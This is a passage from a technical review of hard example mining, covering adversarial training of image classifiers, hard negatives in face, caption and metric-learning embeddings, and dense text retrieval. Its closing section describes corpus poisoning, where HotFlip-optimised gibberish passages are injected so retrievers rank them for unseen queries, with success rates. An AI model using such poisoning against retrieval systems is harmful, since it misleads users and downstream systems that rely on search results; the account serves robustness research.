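| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Robust accuracy rose by 1.56 points even though the network trained on a fifth less data, but clean accuracy fell by 2.49 points. Of the 10,000 test images, the network classified about 156 more correctly under attack and about 249 fewer correctly without an attack. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often a system will face an attacker.

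The benefit also depends on how many images one removes. Robust accuracy rose until about 20% of the images were gone and then began to fall, and the turning point differed between budgets. Finding the right threshold for a new dataset requires trying several, and Lee and colleagues describe the search as intractable. In this series of tests, they removed the images only from pass 90 onwards, so the network had already learned from them. The tests therefore mainly show the effect of leaving the images out when the learning rate falls.

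Other results make the effect look less general. Removing the hardest 10% of examples raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 52.56% under the stronger Adaptive Auto Attack, but slightly lowered it under plain PGD, from 56.44% to 56.18%. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, removal lowered accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack too, from 83.04% to 82.70%.

Much of the gain from pruning may come from removing more images from a few difficult classes, rather than from removing the hardest images in each class. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images overall, TRADES improved from 54.08% to 54.64%, but removing the hardest 10% within each class raised it only to 54.22%. Three other measures of hardness gave the same pattern, and with each of them class-balanced removal changed the result by at most 0.1 points. Lee and colleagues instead conclude that removing the same share of every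 class keeps harmful images in the training set.

### Why an attack affects hard examples more

Lee and colleagues explain their results with two simple models. The first is a linear classifier with the logistic loss and weights of length 1. An example's pull on the weights is proportional to an error term, $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is its margin. An attack of size 1 lowers every margin by 1:

| Example | Margin | Error term | Margin after attack | Error term after attack | Increase |
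|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | 0.6225 | 0.245 |
| Easy | 4 | 0.0180 | 3 | 0.0474 | 0.029 |

The attack raises the hard example's error term about eight times as much as the easy example's. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap between the two terms widens whenever the hard example starts on the right side of the boundary and the attack is smaller than the average of the two margins. This happens because the logistic curve is steep near a margin of zero and almost flat at 4. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where larger attack budgets greatly increased the error on hard images and hardly changed it on easy ones.

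This explains why adversarial training makes hard images even harder to fit, but not why fitting them should do harm, because a model can still learn the right boundary from a difficult example.

The second model addresses the harm by assuming that hard examples lack robust features. It gives each example three kinds of feature, with these average values for a label $y$ of +1 or −1:

| Feature | Normal examples | Hard examples in training | Hard examples in testing |
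|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | $\eta y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Fragile | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |
| Memorized | 0 | $\eta y$ | $\beta\eta y$ |

In this table, $\eta$ is the strength of a robust feature, and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The attacker's budget lies between $\beta\eta$ and $\eta$, so an attacker can reverse a fragile feature but not a robust one. The memorized feature stands for whatever lets a network recognize a particular training image. It seems robust during training but is fragile on new images.

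Adversarial training gives the fragile features a weight of zero and weights the robust and memorized features in proportion to the numbers of normal and hard examples. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the weights are 0.97 and 0.24. Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test examples. Clean accuracy falls on normal examples and rises on hard ones, which fits the trade-off in their pruning experiment.

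The proof, however, assumes that the classifier adds a nonzero constant to its score. A normal test example has a memorized feature of 0, so its score is 0.97 times its robust feature plus the constant. Without the constant, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.97 can't change the sign of the score, and the hard examples do no harm. The two classes in this model are mirror images and equally common, so there is no obvious reason for the constant to be nonzero. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that memorizing hard examples reduces robustness, and the claim depends on the experiments.

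### Testing whether networks memorize hard images

Lee and colleagues tested the assumption behind the second model by training one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images. Under attack, the first network learned to classify up to 100% of those images correctly, and the second classified none of them correctly. In the same test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still did well on them.

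Part of this contrast comes from how they chose the images, which were the ones a network had misclassified most often even without an attack and while training on them. A network that never saw these images was therefore very unlikely to classify them correctly under attack. The 100% is more informative because it shows that the network can learn to defend images from which it apparently learns nothing general.

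In another test, they gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. These are the results at the end of training, after robust overfitting had set in:

| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

Training on the hard images with their true labels gave robust accuracy only 0.4 points higher than training on them with random labels, and removing the images gave better robust accuracy than either. The true labels did clearly help clean accuracy. When Lee and colleagues instead randomized the labels of the 5,000 easiest images, robust accuracy fell steadily during training.

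The 2.7-point gain from removal is also much larger than the 0.8-point gain from removing 10% in the earlier comparison. Training in that comparison ended ten passes after the first learning-rate cut, which left little time for robust overfitting. Removing hard images thus seems mainly to prevent damage late in training, much of which stopping early also prevents.

These tests fit the assumption that hard images contain only fragile and memorized features, and Lee and colleagues conclude that they support it "to a certain degree". A milder assumption would fit them almost as well. A hard image, such as one of a cat seen from directly above, may have robust features that few other training images share. A network that had never seen a similar image would fail on this one, but it could learn those features by training on it. The milder assumption also better explains why robust accuracy falls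 when more than about 20% of the images are removed, and why hard images help when training stops early.

### Softer labels for harder images

Since no threshold cleanly separates harmful images from useful ones, Lee and colleagues developed a method that keeps them all. An ordinary label demands a probability of 1 for the correct class. Label smoothing demands slightly less and shares the rest among the other classes. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, makes the demand depend on the image:

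$$\lambda_i = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the target probability for the correct class, and $s_i$ is the image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\lambda$ is the target for the hardest image. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the hardest image has a target of 0.5 for the correct class and 0.056 for each of the others. An image with a difficulty of 0.2 has a target of 0.9, and the easiest image keeps its ordinary label. The loss on an image is lowest when the network's probabilities match the targets, so training stops raising the correct class's probability for the hardest image once it reaches 0.5.

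Lee and colleagues measured difficulty during the first 90 passes and applied the softer labels for the last 20. For comparison, they also smoothed all labels equally, with almost the same average target on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust | SVHN, robust | STL-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 87.19% | 51.80% | 27.36% | 35.20% | 33.12% |
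| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 28.05% | 40.87% | 33.15% |
| Equal label smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 27.67% | 38.44% | 32.05% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 87.13% | 54.03% | 29.33% | 42.01% | 34.75% |

On CIFAR-10, equal smoothing gained 0.2 points and smoothing by difficulty gained 2.2, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The benefit must come from concentrating the smoothing on hard images. This is better evidence that fitting hard labels too closely does harm than the pruning results are, because the comparison keeps both the images and the average amount of smoothing the same.

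Robust accuracy also rose more for the five hardest classes (from 35.98% to 39.44%) than for the five easiest (from 67.62% to 68.66%). The method's overall gain therefore can't come from neglecting difficult classes, as a gain from pruning could.

The measured improvement also depends on the attack. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD but by only 6.8 points under Adaptive Auto Attack, and Lee and colleagues note that this resembles gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, they also tested with RayS, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels. Accuracy rose from 61.13% to 62.14%, so the improvement seems real but may be smaller than 2.2 points.

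Giving hard images less weight, the opposite of mining by reweighting, also helped. Weights based on the same difficulty scores gave 53.20% robust accuracy and 86.10% clean accuracy. Softer labels did better on both measures, perhaps because a low weight only slows the network's fitting of a strict label, while a soft label removes the reason to fit it.

Liu and colleagues had earlier tried both ideas in a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from one pass to the next. Weighting each image by the probability of its true label under attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Replacing the labels with a mixture of the true label and a running average of the network's own outputs raised it to 51.17%. When Lee and colleagues tried these methods in standard adversarial training, the weighting failed, with only 25.91% clean accuracy, while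 the adjusted labels still raised robust accuracy by about one percentage point. The weighting may have failed because an image that the network gets wrong loses weight and then becomes even less likely to be learned.

Two older remedies for robust overfitting also make hard images easier to fit, although neither selects them explicitly. Instance-adaptive training gives each image its own perturbation budget and reduces it when the attack succeeds. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between an image's budget and how easy the image was. Self-adaptive training replaces labels with running averages of the network's outputs, and it gave the hardest tenth of the images a weight of only about 0.4.

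All these results come from images at most 64 pixels wide and original training sets of 5,000 to about 73,000 images. The gain also shrank with stronger training methods. When Lee and colleagues added a million synthetic images, smoothing by difficulty raised robust accuracy only from 57.26% to 57.81%. The most robust networks train mostly on synthetic images, so a few unusual photographs may have little effect on them.

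### Evidence that the culprits have small losses

Yu and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They noticed that adversarial training with a small budget, which causes no robust overfitting, leaves mostly images with small losses, while training with a large budget leaves a mix of small and large losses. They therefore removed either the small-loss or the large-loss images during training with a budget of 8/255.

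Removing images with large losses, starting around the learning-rate cut, did not prevent a significant fall in robust test accuracy. Removing images with small losses, starting at the beginning of training, eliminated the fall. Yu and colleagues concluded that the fall comes from images on which the attack has become too weak to challenge the network.

Much of the conflict comes from two different definitions of hardness. Liu and colleagues averaged an image's loss over all of training, while Yu and colleagues used its current loss. An image that the network misclassified for 100 passes and then memorized is hard by the first definition but has a small loss by the second. Yu and colleagues found that images of roughly this kind, whose losses became small only after the learning-rate cut, caused most of the harm. Images with small losses from the beginning contributed much less.

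The two accounts are still not fully consistent. If memorizing the hardest images were the only cause, removing large-loss images at the cut should have stopped the fall. Images of medium difficulty probably contribute too. The figures from Lee and colleagues also suggest this, since the network trained without the 5,000 hardest images ended at 48.81%, well below the 52.56% that a similarly pruned network reached on the shorter schedule.

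Yu and colleagues turned their finding into a method that keeps the small-loss images but prevents the network from fitting them closely. Whenever an image's loss falls below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct class, the method takes one of two steps. It either scales the loss back up to 1.5 or temporarily changes the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 they obtained these robust accuracies:

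| Method | PGD, best | PGD, end of training | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Scaled losses | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Changed weights | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Both versions nearly eliminated robust overfitting, but scaling the losses produced a network with little true robustness. Scaling is a form of reweighting that here gives more weight to the images with the smallest losses. GAIRAT gave more weight to the opposite kind of image and also failed under strong attacks. Very uneven weights therefore seem to be a problem whichever images get more weight.

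Changing the weights did improve robustness under AutoAttack. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that late in basic adversarial training, more than 40% of the images had a loss below 0.5. With this version of Yu and colleagues' method, the share was only 20%, and the average probability of the correct class stayed around 0.4. The method thus prevents confident fitting in general, including the late memorization that Liu and colleagues blame.

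### Labels that no longer match the picture

A third explanation is that adversarial training reuses the labels of clean images, which may no longer fit once an attack has made the images more ambiguous. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat this mismatch as label noise. If attacked images of a certain kind should count as cats with a probability of only 90%, labelling all of them "cat" has the same effect as mislabelling 10% of them. A small mismatch can add up to a lot of noise because it affects every image.

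They proved a lower bound on this noise for attacks made against an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probability of each label. Leaving out a term for the finite number of images, the bound is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

The data quality $q$ is the average probability that an image's label is right. $L$ limits the slope of the true probabilities around each image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are their smallest and largest curvature. For small budgets, the noise rises with the budget and with the ambiguity of the data. This would explain why robust overfitting disappears at small budgets and why hard images, many of which are already ambiguous, are the most harmful.

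Dong, Liu and Shang tested the idea outside adversarial training by perturbing 5,000 images once and then running ordinary training on the fixed result. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation budget was large, but it did not overfit when they added random noise instead, even at an extreme strength of 80/255. Changing the images is therefore not enough to cause overfitting, and the change has to blur the distinction between classes. In adversarial training, selecting the images that a group of networks classified most confidently for use as training data also reduced overfitting.

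In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error can fall, rise and then fall again. If adversarial training also involves label noise, its robust test error could follow the same pattern. Dong, Liu and Shang trained a large network adversarially for far longer than usual and found that its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 passes through the training data. A medium-sized network showed only the rise, and in a small one the error fell throughout.

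In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how much a network can memorize under attack by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Basic adversarial training made no progress on this data, but TRADES reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Both methods used the same network, so the failure came from the training method rather than a lack of capacity. TRADES fits the clean images first and their perturbed versions later. Basic adversarial training also succeeded when the researchers started with the loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the loss on perturbed ones.

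They argue that robust overfitting comes from memorizing strict labels for images close to the decision boundary, where lower confidence would be right. This agrees with the success of difficulty-based smoothing, which lowers the required confidence for just those images. It also fits the finding that giving the hardest images random labels had little effect on robust accuracy, since a model may learn hardly more from a strict label than from a random one when the attack has made the image ambiguous.

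Wrong labels can also make networks vulnerable in ordinary training, where mining usually takes place. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes image classifiers that memorized training data with some random labels. As the share of random labels grew, the error under a PGD attack rose sharply, while the error on clean test images rose much more slowly. Early stopping reduced the vulnerability because the networks memorized fewer of the wrong labels. Mining tends to select mislabelled images, and if it leads a network to memorize them, it can make the network easier to attack with little loss of clean accuracy.

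## Mined negatives in embedding and retrieval models

Hard negative mining is now most common in models that compare inputs instead of assigning them to fixed classes. A face recognition system can't have a class for everyone it may be shown, so its network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training places photographs of the same person close together. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used 128 numbers per face and scaled every embedding to length 1. The system treats two photographs as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold, so it also works for people who were not in the training data.

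### The triplet loss

FaceNet learns from triplets. Each contains an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ (another photograph of the same person) and a negative $n$ (a photograph of someone else). With $f(x)$ for the embedding of $x$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2-\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2+\alpha\big)$$

The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least $\alpha$, measured in squared distance. Most papers call $\alpha$ the margin, but "required gap" avoids confusion with the margin of a classifier. FaceNet set it to 0.2. If the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5, three possible negatives give these losses:

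| Negative | Squared distance from anchor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.4 | 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An easy triplet has no gradient, like an example beyond the margin of a support vector machine. Most triplets become easy soon after training starts because two random people rarely look alike. There are also far too many triplets to try them all. In a batch of 1,800 faces that includes 40 of one person, that person alone provides 40 × 39 × 1,760 triplets, or about 2.7 million. Training on random triplets would spend nearly all its time computing losses of zero, so mining matters more here than for a classifier, whose usual loss never quite reaches zero.

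### Which negatives to choose

The hardest negative for an anchor is the closest face of another person in the whole training set. Finding it is impractical with FaceNet's 100 to 200 million photographs, so Schroff and colleagues searched only within each batch, as OHEM later did in detection. They also excluded negatives closer to the anchor than the positive, and called negatives "semi-hard" if they were farther away than the positive but still within the required gap. In the table, this rule selects the negative at 0.6 and skips the one at 0.3.

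Faghri, Fleet and colleagues (2017), in *VSE++*, dropped that exclusion and used the hardest negative in the batch. (Some later papers call this choice semi-hard too.) Their model places photographs and captions in the same space, so that a photograph can retrieve its caption and the reverse. The earlier loss added up the violations of all the negatives, while theirs keeps only the largest. For a photograph $i$ with caption $c$ and similarity $s$, the two versions are

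$$\text{sum:}\;\sum_{c'}\max\big(0,\;\alpha-s(i,c)+s(i,c')\big) \qquad\quad \text{largest:}\;\max_{c'}\,\max\big(0,\;\alpha-s(i,c)+s(i,c')\big)$$

A second term does the same for wrong photographs with a given caption.

The difference matters because retrieval fails if even one wrong caption scores higher than the right one. Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$. If one wrong caption is more similar to the photograph than the right caption by 0.1, its violation is 0.3 and the search returns the wrong result. If four wrong captions each trail the right one by 0.1, each violation is 0.1 and the search succeeds. Summing the violations gives 0.3 for the failed search and 0.4 for the successful one, so the success is penalised more. Using only the largest violation gives 0.3 and 0.1, so the failure is penalised more.

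Faghri and colleagues measured recall at 1, the share of queries for which the first result is correct, on sets of 1,000 COCO photographs:

| Image network and training images | Captions: sum | Captions: hardest | Images: sum | Images: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, one fixed crop per image | 43.2% | 43.6% | 33.0% | 33.7% |
| VGG19, random crops | 43.1% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-152, random crops, more images, image network also trained | 56.0% | 64.6% | 43.7% | 52.0% |

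Training on the hardest negatives barely helped with fixed crops, but it improved caption results by 8.6 points in the strongest setting. Mining therefore seems worthwhile only with varied training data and a capable network.

Many newer embedding models use a contrastive loss, which compares the positive with all the negatives at once:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

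Here $s_+$ is the similarity of the true pair, $s_j$ is that of negative $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. This loss does some soft mining by itself, because each negative's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $e^{s_j/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a negative with a similarity of 0.8 contributes about 148 times as much as one with 0.3. Explicitly favouring hard negatives can still help. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) reports that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.08% to 88.47% even when each comparison already had 65,536 negatives. The larger benefit was faster training. On STL-10, the method needed 60 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 400.

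### Collapse and false negatives

Schroff and colleagues found that selecting the hardest negatives early in training could produce a collapsed model, which gives every image the same embedding. All distances in a collapsed model are zero, so every triplet has a loss of exactly $\alpha$, here 0.2. Collapse would therefore halve the loss of the hard triplet in the table, from 0.4 to 0.2, but double the loss of the semi-hard triplet, from 0.1 to 0.2. If training uses mostly hard triplets before the network can tell people apart, collapsing is an easy way to lower the loss. With semi-hard triplets, collapsing would raise the loss, because their loss is always below $\alpha$.

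Skipping the hardest negatives leaves out the cases in which the embedding is most wrong. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, derived why triplets containing these negatives make training fail, and changed the loss so that training could use them. This improved image retrieval on datasets with a lot of variation within each class.

The other danger is false negatives, which are true matches labeled as non-matches. A caption such as "a man riding a wave" fits hundreds of photographs, but the dataset pairs it with only one. As the model improves, it ranks the other correct photographs higher, and mining then selects them as the model's worst mistakes. The same problem occurs in face detection when annotators overlook faces in the training images.

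Faghri and colleagues pointed out that searching for negatives only within a batch gives some protection against false negatives. By their reasoning, a random batch of 128 pairs almost certainly contains a negative from the hardest tenth of the dataset, but has only a 12% chance of containing one from the hardest thousandth, where false negatives are probably concentrated.

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) cites experiments that link the adversarial vulnerability of contrastive learning to false negatives. These are common in training without labels, because any other image counts as a negative, even if it belongs to the same class. With ten equally common classes, one in ten random negatives is false, and choosing negatives for their similarity to the anchor raises that share unless the method corrects for it.

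### Changing only the negatives

An attack on an embedding model moves an image's embedding instead of its class score. It can push a photograph away from its true matches or move a chosen result up or down the ranking. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, tested several ways of choosing triplets on CUB, a set of bird photographs, with the same network and loss throughout. They summarised robustness as the average of ten scores from PGD attacks with 32 steps and a budget of 8/255, where a higher average is better. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), had compared most of the same choices under a form of adversarial training called anti-collapse training. The table combines the two:

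| Choice of triplets | Ordinary training: recall at 1 | Ordinary training: robustness | Anti-collapse training: recall at 1 | Anti-collapse training: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9% | 3.8 | 27.5% | 33.9 |
| Semi-hard | 44.0% | 5.0 | 20.3% | 39.4 |
| Soft-hard (hard positives too) | 55.7% | 6.2 | 39.4% | 24.2 |
| Distance-weighted | 51.4% | 4.9 | 18.5% | 12.6 |
| Hardest in batch | 48.9% | 5.0 | – | – |

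The columns for ordinary training come close to a direct test of whether mining makes a network harder to attack. The choice of triplets changed recall by up to 12 points, but every model remained almost defenceless. The small lead of soft-hard selection is doubtful because it comes almost entirely from one of the ten scores, which measures how far an attack can move an embedding. That attack reduced recall to zero, as it did with random triplets.

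The experiment covers only one dataset and one network. Its perturbation budget of 8/255 defeats nearly any network that wasn't adversarially trained, so it could hide a modest benefit that would appear at a smaller budget.

Anti-collapse training perturbs the positive and the negative until their embeddings nearly meet, then trains the network to separate them. Its results depend heavily on the choice of triplets. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* attributes the high score of semi-hard triplets to their starting positions, since an attack can more easily bring together two images that are already close. It attributes the poor result of distance-weighted selection to the very distant negatives that this method often picks. But when Zhou and Patel measured the triplets before training, distance-weighted ones were among the hardest on average, so the second explanation is uncertain.

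Among the first three choices, more robustness came with lower recall, so mining seems to shift the balance between the two here.

### Mined negatives in adversarial training

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, added a triplet loss to the adversarial training of image classifiers. They had noticed that an attack moves an image's internal representation towards those of images in the wrong class, often into the middle of them. The triplet loss is meant to counter this and is computed on the network's second-to-last layer. The anchor is the attacked image, the positive is a clean image of the same class, and the negative is the closest clean image of another class in the batch. The attack is still designed to raise only the usual classification loss.

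They also trained a version with random negatives, which isolates the effect of mining. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 20 restarts | CW | Attacks transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% | 46.97% | 62.83% |
| With random negatives | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% | 49.66% | 65.96% |
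| With mined negatives | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% | 50.69% | 70.63% |

Mined negatives did better than random ones in every column. Under the strongest PGD attack, mined negatives gained 4.8 points over basic adversarial training, while random ones gave almost no gain. A random image of another class usually lies so far from the attacked image that it already satisfies the required gap, so the network learns nothing from it.

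The advantage was much smaller on other data. Under PGD with 20 restarts, it was 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.66 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The tests also predate AutoAttack, under which the apparent gains of several reweighting methods later disappeared. A complete reversal is less likely here because the method also showed an improvement under CW and transferred attacks.

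Mao and colleagues then varied how many images they searched for each negative. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.71% with 250 candidates, 51.22% with 1,000 and 50.20% with 2,000. They concluded that very hard negatives are harmful, but these differences are only about twice the run-to-run variation that Wang and colleagues measured for basic adversarial training.

Hard negatives have also had little effect when used indirectly in adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) used a contrastive loss to guide the generation of extra training images. Adding hard negative mining to that loss changed robust accuracy from 52.74% to 53.19% with 50,000 generated images, and from 56.28% to 56.12% with a million.

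**Controlling the hardness.** Zhou and Patel's own method addresses the danger of collapse, which is greater when an attack makes the triplets even harder. They define a triplet's hardness as

$$H = d(a,p)-d(a,n)$$

where $d$ is ordinary distance between embeddings of length 1, so $H$ lies between −2 and 2. Full adversarial training would push $H$ as high as the budget allows. Their method instead chooses a target $H_D$ and stops the attack once it gets there, by minimising

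$$\max\big(0,\;H_D-H(a+\delta_a,\,p+\delta_p,\,n+\delta_n)\big)^2$$

The target starts at −0.2 and rises towards 0 as the training loss falls, so the attack is weak at first and gets stronger as the network improves. Suppose the positive is at a distance of 0.7 and the negative at 0.9. The hardness is then −0.2, and with a required gap of 0.2 there is no loss. If the target has risen to −0.1, the attack may stop at distances of 0.75 and 0.85, which gives the triplet a loss of 0.1.

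In one test, a constant target of 0 collapsed the model, and its recall on clean images fell to 0.8%, compared with 36.8% for a constant target of −0.1. The collapsed model still had a robustness score of 29.7, not far below the 32.4 of the model with a gradually rising target, so a high robustness score means little unless recall on clean images is also high.

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, criticised the score for other reasons, including that it ignores where a result ranked before the attack. Their replacement measures how much of the intended change an attack achieves, and it leaves out the distance that an embedding moves. It gives these results, with recall on clean images in brackets:

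| Training | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-collapse | 40.3 (27.5%) | 41.4 (43.4%) | 54.9 (47.5%) |
| Zhou and Patel | 47.2 (34.9%) | 52.9 (60.2%) | 77.7 (46.8%) |
| Tian and colleagues | 51.6 (34.9%) | 57.2 (60.7%) | 81.3 (48.3%) |

Models without adversarial training scored at most 3.5. Zhou and Patel's method still beats anti-collapse training on the new measure, and its recall was much better on two of the three datasets. They acknowledge that the good recall comes largely from soft-hard selection. But anti-collapse training with the same selection scored only 24.2 for robustness on the bird photographs, compared with 36.0 for their method, so controlling the hardness of the attack also helped.

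Tian and colleagues made further gains by perturbing the anchor of each triplet in one batch and the other two images in the next, and by stopping the attack when a measure of impending collapse crosses zero. Their results suggest that hard triplets are useful as long as training doesn't collapse.

Some work on contrastive learning treats adversarial examples as hard negatives. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) gives adversarial images extra weight and pushes them away from surrounding data. A survey, *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (2022), distinguishes mined negatives from adversarial ones because only the adversarial ones come from maximising the contrastive loss.

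### Mined and crafted passages in text retrieval

A dense retriever searches text by embedding the user's query and every passage in a collection, called the corpus, and returning the passages whose embeddings have the largest inner product with the query's. Training data consist of questions paired with passages that answer them. Passages paired with other questions in the same batch can be reused as negatives, but most are about unrelated subjects and are too easy to rule out.

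DPR, a widely used retriever from 2020, adds negative passages that rank highly in a keyword search but don't contain the answer. ANCE, from the same year, searches for negatives across the entire corpus with a recent copy of the model being trained, much as Sung and Poggio ran their unfinished face detector over new pictures.

False negatives are a particular problem in this search because a corpus of millions of passages may hold many good answers to a question. Annotators usually mark only one or a few of them. Newer methods therefore limit how hard a negative may be, as FaceNet did. NV-Retriever, a 2024 method from NVIDIA, discards candidates that score too close to the true match. The loss for Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 Embedding models ignores negatives that score well above the true match.

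Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, showed how an attacker can exploit dense retrievers by adding a few passages to the corpus. For a set of queries $Q$, the attack looks for a passage $a$ that maximises the average similarity

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E_q(q)\cdot E_p(a)$$

where $E_q$ and $E_p$ are the embeddings of queries and passages. This average equals the inner product of $E_p(a)$ with the mean of the query embeddings, so a single passage can suit many queries if their embeddings point in roughly the same direction. To make several passages, the attacker groups similar queries and writes one passage for each group.

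The search starts from a real passage of 50 tokens (words or parts of words). At each of 5,000 steps, it picks a random position and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement token would raise the similarity most, a technique called HotFlip. The resulting passage is mostly gibberish.

Unlike the adversarial images in earlier experiments, such a passage does not have to stay close to an original. It is better described as an artificial hard negative, an irrelevant passage that the model scores as relevant. Mining searches only the few million passages that exist, whereas a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $10^{224}$ passages of 50 tokens.

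Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a crafted passage appeared in the top 20 results for a query that the attacker had not used. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a corpus of 2.6 million passages, the success rates were:

| Retriever | 1 crafted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without labelled pairs | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, then trained on labelled pairs | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
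| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |

With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every retriever. The passages made for Contriever also worked on other collections, including financial questions, where 50 passages were enough to succeed on 94.1% of queries. Passages made for one model didn't transfer to others, with success below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever. The attack also failed against BM25, a standard keyword search method.

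To get these results, an attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. The method also assumes access to a complete set of training queries, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes.

No published experiment appears to have compared how well text retrievers resist crafted passages when they differ only in their mined negatives. DPR and ANCE mine negatives differently, but they also differ in other ways, such as their training data. ANCE was more vulnerable than both versions of DPR on Natural Questions, but slightly less vulnerable on MS MARCO, another set of search queries (11.6% against 13.9% and 16.3%). Training Contriever on labelled pairs made it much harder to attack with one passage, but that training added labels and new data as well as negatives.

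*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) ran HotFlip attacks against newer retrievers built on large language models and found that success varied substantially with the retriever, the dataset and the number of crafted passages. Because of this variation, comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of the negatives used to train them.

The nearest evidence comes from training on the crafted passages themselves. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a faster attack that makes it practical to generate many such passages. In preliminary results, adversarial training on these passages reduced the attack's success rate without harming ordinary retrieval. Mined passages would probably protect a retriever less against this kind of attack, because they are real text and share little with the gibberish that fools the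 model.
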